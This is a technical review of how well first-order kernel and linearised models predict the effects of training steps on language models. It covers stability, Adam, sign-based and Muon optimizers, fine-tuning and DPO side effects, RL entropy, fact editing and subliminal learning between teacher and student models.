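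Meterez and colleagues reply that the other group's tests ran for at most 50 steps, which is very little text when batches are small. Their own test at a batch size of 64 could run for about 4,600 steps. The objection is convincing, because in the rare-example case a 50-step test with batches of one would miss the dangerous example about 60% of the time. The other group also varied only the learning rate, so its tests can't separate instability caused by long steps from instability caused by noisy batches. But the two groups tested different models and treated negative curvature differently, so a longer version of the same test is needed to settle the matter.

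Both sets of experiments show that a quadratic loss with fixed curvature would diverge at, or slightly above, the learning rates people use, but neither directly tests predictions of logits. The linearised model with an exact softmax agrees with real pretraining for longer, which suggests it is less fragile. Still, if real training stays stable because its curvature changes, a model with a fixed Jacobian omits part of what keeps training stable.

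### Small differences that grow

Small errors in the weights can grow a great deal without making the loss diverge, so stable training doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of individual predictions. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured this growth in a model with 77 million weights. They changed the weights at a checkpoint by one part in 100,000 in a random direction, then trained the original and the altered copy on identical batches.

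The two copies disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases after only 200 steps of training from step 2,000 of a 5,000-step run. They also gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, although their validation losses were nearly the same. Changes made at step 2,000 led to about 27% disagreement after 1,000 steps of further training, compared with between 1% and 1.5% for changes made at step 4,000. The average disagreement in OLMo-1B, a larger open model, was 2.3%.

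The losses can agree because many predictions are near ties. If two tokens have probabilities of 30.1% and 29.9%, a tiny change in their logits reverses their order but barely affects the loss. Changes that lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others also cancel in the average.

Liu, Xie and colleagues tried to use a local calculation to predict which checkpoints were sensitive. To compute their score, they took a small random change in the weights, passed it through a linearised Adam update three times on one fixed batch, and measured the relative size of the response. Across ten checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with how far apart the two copies' updates were after 200 steps, while the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.98.

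They then tested whether adding the score to simple measures, such as the learning rate and gradient size, improved predictions of each of three training runs from the other two. Adding the score reduced the average error by 6.3% for token disagreement and by 4.0% for the distance between updates, but increased it by 3.4% for the distance between weights and by 4.1% for early growth. With only three runs, none of these differences can be distinguished from chance. The score contains some information, but there is no good evidence that it predicts later divergence better than the learning rate.

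This sensitivity limits any long forecast. A linearised model that trains through a sensitive period will almost certainly end up with weights that differ from the real ones by more than one part in 100,000. It may still predict the average loss well, but it can't reliably predict which token will be most likely in each context. Predictions that use the real weights at every step avoid this problem because their errors don't carry over to later steps.

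### Falling sharpness and small learning rates

Some other measurements suggest that curvature becomes less important as training goes on. Mircea and colleagues found that sharpness along the updates peaked early and then fell, even at a constant learning rate. But Kalra and colleagues found that in checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained on 4 trillion tokens, sharpness fell quickly at first and then rose for the rest of pretraining.

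These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups used different measures. Mircea and colleagues measured curvature per unit of distance. Kalra and colleagues measured how large the learning rate must be to make the loss rise, which depends on the curvature relative to the slope. If the curvature halves while the slope falls to a quarter, the first measure halves, but the ratio of curvature to slope doubles. OLMo-2's learning rate also decayed during training, which raised the stability limit and allowed sharpness to grow further.

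The same distinction explains how single tokens can behave almost linearly near the edge of stability. When the changes on individual tokens nearly cancel, a second-order error that is tiny on each token can still make the average loss rise when it was predicted to fall.

Fine-tuning usually happens further from the edge because its learning rates are often at least ten times lower than in pretraining. If a model at the edge for one learning rate is fine-tuned at a tenth of that rate, and the curvature is the same on the new data, second-order terms cancel only about a tenth of the predicted fall in loss along the sharpest direction. Sharpness could then rise towards the new limit, but a short run may finish before it gets there. Reinforcement learning commonly uses even smaller rates, so the same argument should apply, though none of these stability experiments tested it.

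A small learning rate is less reassuring when the prediction concerns text other than the training text. Kalra and colleagues took updates for OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of mathematical and general pretraining text, and measured how large the learning rate could be before a step raised the loss on each kind of text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the limit for general text was about a tenth of the limit for other tasks. They then fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens at various rates. Scores on mathematical problems generally improved most at rates above the limit for general text. At those rates, a first-order prediction of the change in loss on general text would have the wrong sign. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were best preserved at rates below that limit.

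## Does the prediction survive Adam?

The usual kernel formula holds only for plain gradient descent, which is rarely used to train language models. The formula multiplies two Jacobians because gradient descent on a text $u$ changes the weights by $-\eta J(u)^{\top}r(u)$. Adam computes a different update from the same gradient, so it needs a different kernel.

### What Adam does with a gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. The first, $m$, averages recent gradients and gives the weights momentum. The second, $v$, averages the squared gradients, so $\sqrt v$ measures how large that weight's gradients have recently been. A new gradient $g$ updates the averages to

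$$m'=\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v'=\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2$$

and the weight then changes by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m'}{\sqrt{\hat v'}+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda\,\theta$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction on each step. AdamW is the version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate term. Common settings are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.95 to 0.999 for $\beta_2$.

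Suppose one weight's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 1. Plain gradient descent moves the second weight a thousand times as far as the first, but Adam moves both by about $\eta$ per step.

### Predictions from the actual update

The one-step prediction $J(o)\,\Delta\theta$ still works, because it uses the weight change that Adam actually made. Mircea and colleagues' near-perfect correlations on single tokens came from AdamW updates. Once the correction for the zero start has faded, the prediction splits into

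$$\Delta z(o)\approx-\eta\,J(o)\,D\,\big[(1-\beta_1)\,g+\beta_1m\big]-\eta\lambda\,J(o)\,\theta$$

where $D$ is a diagonal table containing $1/(\sqrt{v'}+\epsilon)$ for each weight.

Only the term with $g$ comes directly from the current batch. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, a gradient has a tenth of its total effect on its own step and just over half after seven steps. Most of the change in $o$ after a step on $u$ may therefore come from earlier batches. Weight decay also changes the outputs, even without any training text. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, a weight that gets no gradient for 10,000 steps shrinks to 37% of its original size.

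*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends this accounting to a whole AdamW run. It credits each training example with its current and past gradients, weighted by momentum and divided by the $\sqrt v$ of the step on which they take effect. Weight decay has its own term. The formula is exact because it uses the Jacobian averaged along each step. The paper approximates this average by evaluating the Jacobian at many points.

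With 100 points per step, the reconstruction reproduced every classification of three small trained networks. With ten points, it matched at least 99.7% of classifications for two image classifiers, but only 74.8% for a transformer that did modular addition. Curvature within each step must therefore have mattered a great deal in that transformer, and a first-order prediction misses it because it uses a single point. The shares also don't measure the effect of removing an example, because each example's gradient contributes to the $v$ that divides all the others.

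### A kernel with a frozen preconditioner

To get a kernel, one has to hold $D$ fixed. Once momentum has delivered its full effect, the gradient on $u$ changes the logits on $o$ by

$$\Delta z(o)\approx-\eta\,K_D(o,u)\,r(u),\qquad K_D(o,u)=J(o)\,D\,J(u)^{\top}$$

$D$ is called a preconditioner. This kernel is symmetric, like the plain one, and equals the plain kernel of the same network with each weight measured in different units, so the earlier theory still applies as long as $D$ stays constant.

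Under Adam, the plain kernel can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose that, for two weights, the logit on $o$ has gradient $(10,-1)$ and the logit on $u$ has gradient $(1,2)$. The products for the two weights are $10$ and $-2$, which sum to 8, so a plain gradient descent step that raises the logit on $u$ also raises the one on $o$. Adam divides each product by that weight's $\sqrt v$. If $\sqrt v$ is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the kernel entry becomes $1-20=-19$, and raising the logit on $u$ lowers the one on $o$.

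*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions of how individual training examples change validation loss with the actual changes after one Adam step. The correlation was 0.84 when the predictions assumed plain gradient descent and 0.999 when they used Adam's update. The Adam-aware correlation stayed above 0.96 for learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$.

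The paper's abstract reports a much lower correlation, about 0.11, for the plain-gradient scores. That figure compares scores from separate Adam and plain-gradient runs, whose weights also diverge during training, so it overstates the error from using the wrong kernel. The 0.84 correlation is a better measure of that error. It is high enough to rank examples roughly, but it leaves nearly 30% of the variation between them unexplained.

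A preconditioned kernel can also predict training beyond one step. Hwang, Park and colleagues (*The Race Is Decided Early!*, 2026) studied a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The model eventually settles on one answer to each question, often a wrong one. Before training, they computed $K_D$ for three models, with $D$ based on the expected squared gradients at the start, and simulated the training with that kernel held fixed.

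The simulations had no fitted constants, yet they predicted the winning answers of real LoRA runs better than a logistic model fitted to the outcomes. This held even when up to 64 questions shared the same weights. The details of the kernel mattered, because when the researchers replaced it with a single number for its overall scale, they had to multiply the step size by 12 to 40 to fit the outcomes. But each answer was a single token, and sampling noise usually decided the winner early, so the kernel didn't have to stay accurate for long.

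A longer forecast also has to update the running averages. A small change in the weights alters the next gradients, which alter $m$ and $v$, which alter later updates. Liu, Xie and colleagues therefore linearise the weights and both averages together, and note that studying the weights alone is not enough for AdamW.

### A kernel made from signs

Adam's averages usually contain no past gradients at the start of fine-tuning, so a fixed $D$ describes its updates poorly. On the first step, the corrected averages are $g$ and $g^2$. Adam divides $g$ by its size, leaving only its sign, so every weight whose gradient magnitude is well above $\epsilon$ moves by $\eta$. Malladi and colleagues argue that Adam continues to behave roughly this way early in training if the learning rate is small, because the averaged gradients were computed at nearly the same weights. They found that fine-tuning with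 only the signs of the gradients performed about as well as Adam.

For a model with one output $f$ and residual $r$, the gradient of the loss on $u$ is $r\,\nabla f(u)$. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so

$$\Delta f(o)\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\big[\nabla f(o)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(u))\big]$$

The term in brackets is the sign-based kernel. It isn't symmetric, because Adam normalises the gradient of the training text but not the gradient of the text whose output we want to predict.

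Suppose text A has gradient $(4,1)$ and text B has gradient $(1,-2)$. A step that raises the output on B moves the weights by $\eta(1,-1)$, which raises the output on A by $3\eta$. A step that raises the output on A moves the weights by $\eta(1,1)$, which lowers the output on B by $\eta$. The plain kernel is 2 in both directions.

The formula also no longer depends on the size of the residual, so an example the model already gets almost right moves the weights as far as one it gets badly wrong. Small residuals were one reason to expect fine-tuning to be nearly linear, but on Adam's first steps only a low learning rate keeps the update small.

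Malladi and colleagues tested this kernel and a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. The symmetric version is easier to use because standard kernel regression assumes a symmetric kernel, but it isn't the kernel of the sign-based optimizer. The table gives accuracies on two of their tasks.

| Task | Examples per class | Adam fine-tuning | Symmetric sign kernel | Asymmetric sign kernel |
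|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 16 | 84.0% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| AG News | 64 | 86.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| TREC | 16 | 79.6% | 58.1% | 22.7% |
| TREC | 64 | 92.6% | 82.0% | 21.0% |

On TREC, the theoretically correct asymmetric kernel did far worse than the symmetric one. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the non-standard method they needed for asymmetric regression can cause such failures. These tasks are also a weak test of which kernel is right for Adam. On film reviews (SST-2) with 16 examples per class, for example, the plain kernel and both sign kernels all scored 88.3%.

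### Effects that don't add up

Under plain gradient descent, the update from a batch is the sum of the updates from its examples, so their first-order effects on $o$ also add up. This can fail when the update uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Suppose two examples have gradients $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. Their signs, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, cancel, so adding the separate updates predicts no change in the weights. But the gradients add up to $(2,1)$, whose signs are $(1,1)$, so both weights move by the full learning rate.

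The same problem arises within a single example when there are many logits. The gradient is then a sum with one term per vocabulary token, and taking the sign of that sum is not the same as adding up the signs of its terms. The sign-based formula is exact only for a single output, such as the difference between two logits in a two-class task.

*Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) works this out for infinitely wide networks. With sign-based updates, a fixed sign kernel describes training when the batch size is one, but no such kernel exists for larger batches, even in the limit where the Jacobian stays constant. The change in outputs is still proportional to the learning rate, but it depends nonlinearly on the residuals of the whole batch. For Adam, it also depends on the residuals from every earlier step. One can still compute the first-order prediction, but not as a fixed matrix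 times the current residuals. The conference version, Littwin and Yang's *Adaptive Optimization in the ∞-Width Limit* (2023), also reports that networks in the constant-Jacobian limit learn no features.

Adam also weakens the argument that a wide enough network has a fixed kernel. Under the usual set-up, with the largest learning rate that stays stable as the network widens, plain gradient descent does lead to a fixed kernel. Yang and Littwin show that Adam leads to feature learning instead, provided that $\epsilon$ is negligible. Widening a language model trained this way would therefore not make its kernel constant.

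*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes the poor performance of infinite-width kernels to plain gradient descent rather than to the lack of feature learning, which is the usual explanation. It reports that a limit based on Adam-like training closes the gap with ordinary networks.

Effects are nearly additive when no single batch changes $v$ much. With $\beta_2$ at 0.999, the newest batch supplies all of the bias-corrected average of squared gradients on the first step, 10% on the tenth and 1% on the hundredth. Freezing $D$ should therefore become more accurate soon after the start, except when gradients are unusually large. If a weight's gradient is ten times its usual size, $\sqrt v$ grows by 5% when $\beta_2$ is 0.999, but by a factor of 2.4 when it is 0.95. Ding and colleagues make the effects additive by definition by scoring each example as if the optimizer's state were fixed.

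### Rare tokens

Some tokens don't appear in any batch for thousands of steps. During that time, their rows of the input embedding matrix get no gradient, and $v$ for those rows decays towards zero. When one of these tokens returns, Adam divides its gradient by a very small number.

Suppose a weight's gradients used to have size 1, and it then gets none for 10,000 steps. With $\beta_2$ at 0.999, $\sqrt v$ falls to 0.0067. When a new gradient of size 1 arrives, Adam adds it to $v$ before dividing, which raises $\sqrt v$ to 0.032. That gradient then moves the weight about 31 times as far as it would have when gradients were regular, though momentum spreads the movement over several steps. If $v$ were frozen just before this gradient arrived, the factor would be about 149, so a frozen preconditioner overestimates a jump that is already large.

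Because of such jumps, Meterez and colleagues filtered out the 1% of sequences with the largest preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrices in their stability tests. Neurons that rarely activate can cause the same problem. With batches of 1,024 sequences, the most extreme eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian belonged entirely to the layers that feed such neurons.

Their long-range tests of the linearised model started from Adam's real state and left the optimizer running, so $v$ could respond to a returning token. The filter applied to the tests with a frozen preconditioner, so those tests provide little evidence about the 1% of sequences where freezing does the most harm. Using $K_D$ to predict the effect of a text with rare words has the same problem.

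### Lion, Muon and other optimizers

Lion, another optimizer, takes the sign of a mixture of momentum and the new gradient. If a weight's momentum is 1 and an example's gradient is −5, a mixture of 90% momentum and 10% gradient gives 0.4. The sign is still positive, so the example has no immediate effect on that weight.

Muon accumulates a momentum matrix for each weight matrix and approximately orthogonalises it, which sets all its singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) to about 1. Each weight's update then depends on the gradients of all the other weights in its matrix, so a separate scaling factor for each weight can't describe it. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) derives an equation for how the kernel of a network's features changes under idealised Muon training, but assumes squared loss and a last layer that adapts much faster than the rest.

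Results about plain kernels don't transfer directly to Muon. According to *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization* (2026), the kernel still controls the size of the gradient, but the fall in loss depends on how well the gradient lines up with the transformed momentum. The paper proves that wide networks trained with Muon can reach a low training loss, but the required width grows with the fifth power of the number of training examples, which alone contributes a factor of $10^{15}$ for 1,000 examples.

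Muon's update can still be linearised around its current momentum, as Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) do in *OptiSelect*. They use frozen versions of five optimizers to choose pretraining texts, scoring each text by how much its update should lower a validation loss. Muon's update does not depend on the overall size of the momentum matrix, so a text whose gradient points exactly along that matrix scores almost zero, however useful that direction is. In their experiments with models of 124 million and 720 million weights, AdamW's scaling gave the best scores for choosing texts, even when the models were trained with Muon.

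## Does the kernel predict what one example does to another?

Researchers mostly apply the kernel to language models to explain side effects of fine-tuning, such as why training on one answer changes a model's other answers. Most of the published evidence is about whether these explanations get the direction of an effect right, rather than its size.

### Three factors

Ren and Sutherland take one step of plain gradient descent on a text $u$ and follow the log-probabilities on another text $o$. The kernel gives the change in the logits, $-\eta K(o,u)\,r(u)$. To get the change in the log-probabilities, one subtracts the average logit change under the model's probabilities $p(o)$. This is the same as multiplying by the matrix $A(o)=I-\mathbf 1\,p(o)^{\top}$, so

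$$\Delta\log p(o)\approx-\eta\,A(o)\,K(o,u)\,r(u)$$

The new factor, $A$, depends only on the model's current predictions for $o$. The formula extends to longer answers because the earlier tokens of a training answer come from the data, so the model doesn't have to generate them.

Ren and Sutherland assumed that the relative influence of examples on each other stays stable during training. They tested this directly only on handwritten digits, computing the size of the kernel between 200 images over 1,000 epochs. The sizes kept changing, but which digits influenced each other most changed little after the first few dozen epochs.

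For language models the computation was too expensive. They instead inferred a lower bound on the kernel's size from the changes they observed:

$$\frac{\|\Delta\log p(o)\|^2}{\|A(o)\|^2\,\|r(u)\|^2}\le\eta^2\,\|K(o,u)\|^2$$

This bound was fairly steady during fine-tuning, which somewhat supports the assumption. But the bound is calculated from the observed change, so it can't test whether the kernel would have predicted that change.

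### What rises and falls during supervised fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland ran their main experiments on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred and a less preferred answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains only on the preferred answers. They regularly measured the log-probability of 14 kinds of response for 500 of the training prompts.

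| Response to a training prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer, which the model trains on | Rises throughout |
| The preferred answer to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| Rephrasings of the preferred answer, or the less preferred answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The preferred answer with its words shuffled, or random words | Falls throughout |

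The second row may explain some hallucinations. Training on question B's answer also makes that answer more likely after question A, so the model may answer A with phrases or facts that belong to B. The models also treated answers written by ChatGPT as similar to one another, regardless of topic.

Ren and Sutherland explain the table by two opposing effects. The probabilities of similar responses rise together because the kernel between them is large, while those of all other responses fall because probabilities must sum to one. They attribute the rise and fall in the third row to the shrinking residual, which weakens the first effect until the second dominates.

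That last step is incomplete. In the formula, a smaller residual shrinks the whole first-order effect, both pull and push, but can't reverse its sign. The reversal must come from a change in the kernel, in the model's probabilities, or in the mix of tokens that still have large residuals. The push must come from competition between individual tokens, in contexts that the answers share or that the model treats as similar. Competition between whole answers is too weak to explain it. In one run, the preferred answers' average log-probability rose from about −130 to −90, but even −90 is a probability of about $10^{-39}$, so they took almost no probability from other answers.

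### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a preferred and a rejected answer together, raising the log-probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The formula therefore has a kernel term for each answer, with opposite signs. Both terms are multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model learns to separate the answers.

DPO is meant to make the rejected answer less likely, but when people or other models wrote the answers in advance, it also makes the preferred answer less likely. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, every response they had tracked during supervised fine-tuning became less likely.

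They trace this to the softmax. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the fourth by gradient ascent on its loss. Training updates only the unembedding matrix, and the learning rate times the kernel is 1. The logits then change by $p-y$, which is +0.7, +0.2, +0.09 and −0.99. The last column of the table shows the result of pushing down the first token instead.

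| Token | Probability before | After pushing down token 4 | After pushing down token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down token 4 frees only 0.008 of probability, but token 1 gains 0.103, nearly all of it from tokens 2 and 3, which training did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in this setting the token pushed down always falls and the most likely of the others always rises. The rest tend to fall when the distribution is already concentrated and the token pushed down is unlikely to begin with.

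The first-order formula is enough to explain it. A token $i$ other than the pushed token $y$ becomes more likely only if

$$p_i>\sum_jp_j^2-p_y$$

When training pushes down token 4, the right-hand side is 0.53, and only token 1 exceeds it. When training pushes down token 1, the right-hand side is −0.16, so every other token gains. Rejected answers that the model generated itself are more like the second case, which may be one reason DPO tends to work better with them.

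The language models behaved as this account predicts. While the tracked answers became less likely under DPO, the total log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which makes the predictions more concentrated, made the other answers lose probability faster.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland included the rejected answers in the supervised stage so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, this made the model slightly worse before DPO. But after four epochs of DPO, its answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

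All of these tests check only the direction of change. Ren and Sutherland didn't predict how far any answer should fall and compare that with the measured fall. Their proof also covers only the downward push, in a model with fixed features. If the preferred and rejected tokens compete in the same context, as they do at the first token of an answer, the two residuals are $p-y^+$ and $p-y^-$, and subtracting one from the other cancels $p$. In the four-token example, raising token 2 and lowering token 4 by one logit each takes token 2 from 0.20 to 0.41 and token 1 from 0.70 to 0.52, so probability isn't squeezed towards the most likely token. The squeezing effect can therefore occur only once the two answers have diverged into contexts that the model treats differently.

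### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generated, and a reward determines how strongly each one counts. Ren and Sutherland left this case to later work, and Tomihari extended the formula to it in January 2026. The extended formula multiplies each sampled answer's term by its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A negative reward reverses the term's sign, so squeezing can occur in reinforcement learning too.

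Tomihari divides the kernel into a representation part, which comes from the unembedding matrix, and a gradient part, which comes from the earlier layers. No two of the measured hidden states had a negative inner product, so the representation part of an update favours the sampled token most in every context measured. Tomihari argues that rewarding sampled tokens makes the model more confident, because it tends to sample tokens it already assigns high probability. This would explain why reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied.

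If every answer earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average, because the residuals average to zero over the model's own samples. Confidence therefore rises systematically only if the reward is higher for answers to which the model already gives higher probability, or if there are few enough samples for chance to matter. Both conditions are common in practice.

In Tomihari's experiments, output entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, falls during training. The unembedding matrix finishes changing before the other layers, and the model learns faster when this matrix is trained alone first. These results fit the theory but don't test the formula's numerical predictions. Tomihari treats the remainder as negligible because learning rates are low and training usually limits the size of gradients.

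Two other groups use first-order estimates of entropy itself. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, study training with automatically checkable rewards, in which performance sometimes collapses. For a sampled token $s$ whose answer did better than average by $a$, they estimate the change in entropy $H$ at that position as

$$\widehat{\Delta H}=-\eta\rho a\Big[p_s(\log p_s+H)-\sum_jp_j^2(\log p_j+H)\Big]$$

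where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. In the four-token example, with $\eta\rho a=0.1$, rewarding token 1 lowers the entropy by 0.014 and rewarding token 2 raises it by 0.034. The formula also covers the squeezing example. Pushing down token 4 with a step of 1 should lower the entropy by 0.228, and the actual fall is 0.209.

A real network is harder to predict because a step on one token changes the logits in other contexts. YSS and colleagues state that their estimate leaves out these interactions and the update's effect on which texts the model will generate next. In kernel terms, the estimate treats each context as having no influence on any other. The similarity that Tomihari found between hidden states suggests that this is far from true. With thousands of tokens in a batch, the omitted terms could together exceed the one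 the estimate keeps, unless they mostly cancel.

In four runs with Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, the estimate, summed over training up to the collapse, had correlations of between 0.52 and 0.94 with the measured entropy. This is weak evidence, since any two quantities that both drift upwards will be correlated.

YSS and colleagues have stronger evidence from intervening on training. When they removed the updates with the largest predicted increases in entropy, training stayed stable throughout the runs for all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also removed the updates with large predicted decreases, training collapsed sooner than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on a set of mathematical problems, it collapsed after about 250 steps instead of 500. Stability therefore depends on the predicted sign of the removed updates, not just on removing updates. They use the estimate only for the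 direction of the change in entropy.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, derive a similar rule for Rényi entropy, which they define as minus the logarithm of $\sum_jp_j^2$. If a step raises one token's logit by a small amount $\delta$, the change is

$$\Delta H_2\approx-2\,\delta\,p_s\left(\frac{p_s}{\sum_jp_j^2}-1\right)$$

Entropy falls if the token's probability is above $\sum_jp_j^2$ and rises if it is below. Feng and colleagues warn that high learning rates or unusually large rewards can make the higher-order terms matter, and that AdamW's momentum adds the influence of earlier gradients to each update. They argue that learning rates are small enough in practice for the estimate to hold. Their method, which trains on only the 10% of tokens with the most distinctive predictions, beat several alternatives on reasoning benchmarks, though this is a test of the method more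 than of the estimate behind it.

### Editing a fact and its negation

Suppose someone edits a model to raise the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Ideally, the edit would not also raise the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is not". Chang and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the second log-probability should fall by as much as the first rises, whatever the direction of the update. For that, the gradients of the two log-probabilities would have to point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

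The measurements cover 410 pairs of statements and use the gradients of the last transformer block and the unembedding matrix. The cosine averaged 0.85 for Qwen3-4B, 0.86 for Qwen3-30B and 0.62 for OLMo-3-7B. A plain gradient step that strengthens a fact should therefore usually strengthen the same answer after the negated prompt. If the two gradients are equally long and their cosine is 0.85, the unwanted rise is 85% as large as the intended one.

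For the unembedding matrix, there is a simple reason. The gradient of the answer's log-probability is the outer product of $y-p$ and the hidden state, so the inner product of two such gradients is the inner product of the $y-p$ vectors times that of the hidden states. Both prompts have the same answer token $t$. Writing $p'$ for the probabilities after the negated prompt, the first factor is

$$(1-p_t)(1-p'_t)+\sum_{j\ne t}p_j\,p'_j$$

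which is never negative. Since the hidden states of two nearly identical sentences will almost certainly point in similar directions, this part of the model can't meet Chang and colleagues' standard. The earlier layers would have to make up for it.

An editor can choose a different direction. With equally long gradients and a cosine of 0.85, raising the fact while leaving the negation unchanged takes a step 1.9 times as long as the plain edit. Lowering the negation by as much as the fact rises takes a step 3.7 times as long. If the curvature is similar in both directions, the second-order error of that longer step is about 13 times that of the plain edit. An edit can look consistent to first order and still miss its target because of the higher-order terms the kernel leaves out.

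Chang and colleagues call their standard deliberately strong, and say that failing it doesn't rule out consistent updates. They also prove that the standard can't extend to chains of facts. Chaining requires combining the gradients for A and B into one gradient for "A and B", and the combination has to behave like a product. Negating both statements reverses the signs of both gradients, which leaves a product unchanged, so "not A and not B" would get the same gradient as "A and B".

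The prediction about negations is still largely untested. Chang and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes only for the edited fact's own logit, after a change to layer 10. They measured the cosines in the last block and did not report how much the negated answers changed after a real edit. An edit with Adam could also behave differently, because Adam rescales each weight's contribution to the inner product. Still, other researchers have found that edits often fail to carry over to the edited fact's negation and other consequences, as one would expect from these cosines.

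### Imitating a teacher with the same initial weights

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, also came to prefer owls.

They proved a theorem that offers a partial explanation. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss $L_T$ and moves by $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student then takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which can be unrelated to the teacher's task. With $J$ for the Jacobian on those inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. For squared error, the student's step with learning rate $\alpha$ is therefore

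$$\Delta_S\approx\alpha\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

To first order, this changes the teacher's loss, evaluated on the student, by

$$\nabla L_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx-\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta=-\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\|J\Delta\|^2$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the step can't raise the teacher's loss, whatever inputs the student trains on. The same argument works for cross-entropy, with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of $J^{\top}J$.

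A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher's step increases both weights by 0.1, and the output the student imitates has gradient $(1,-2)$. The step lowers that output by 0.1, so with $\alpha=1$ the student's step is $(-0.1,0.2)$. The first weight moves the wrong way, but the second moves twice as far in the right direction, so the teacher's loss still falls. If the gradient were $(1,-1)$, the teacher's step wouldn't change the output, so the student's weights wouldn't change either.

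The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not a minimum size. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. Otherwise, most of what the student imitates is the difference between two unrelated models, and the two Jacobians no longer combine into a squared length. The optimizer can also break the guarantee. If Adam tripled the student's move in the first weight, the step would be $(-0.3,0.2)$ and the teacher's loss would rise. The guarantee holds again if teacher and student use the same fixed rescaling, because that is equivalent to measuring the weights in different units.

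*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result from Ren and Sutherland's formula. It uses a small network with one set of outputs for classifying digits and another "ghost" set with no task. Training the teacher on digits changes its ghost outputs only because both sets share the earlier layers. The student imitates the teacher's ghost outputs without seeing a digit, a label or the teacher's classifications, and still learns something about classifying digits.

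The theorem covers only one of the many steps in distillation. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the proof is best read as a local result. As the teacher moves further from the shared starting point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal. Later, the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's movement, even while the teacher gets better at its task. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested the later steps on the digit task with 100 random seeds. The student's imitation gradient stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the gradient for the teacher's task, and this alignment contributed to what the student learned.

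The theorem applies less directly to language models. In the usual experiment, the teacher gets its preference from a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Its weights are then identical to the student's, so $\Delta$ is zero. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt acts much like adding a fixed "steering" vector to the model's hidden states, and that the student learns a similar vector. The theorem's algebra still holds if one replaces the weight change $\Delta$ with the teacher's vector and takes the Jacobian with respect to the hidden states. The student's gradient then has a component towards the teacher's vector, and Blank and colleagues measured a small but consistent one.

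The success of adding the vector directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also predicted which preferences would transfer. Across 16 animals, it had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly the student picked up the preference. There was no transfer for the four animals for which the vector had no effect.

The preferences transferred under Adam but not under plain gradient descent, which is the optimizer the theorem covers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the effect to be too small to notice. Blank and colleagues found that a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated the plain gradient descent updates and masked the component towards the teacher. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which installs the preference as a steering vector from the start, reports that an adaptive optimizer such as Adam isn't strictly necessary in that setting.

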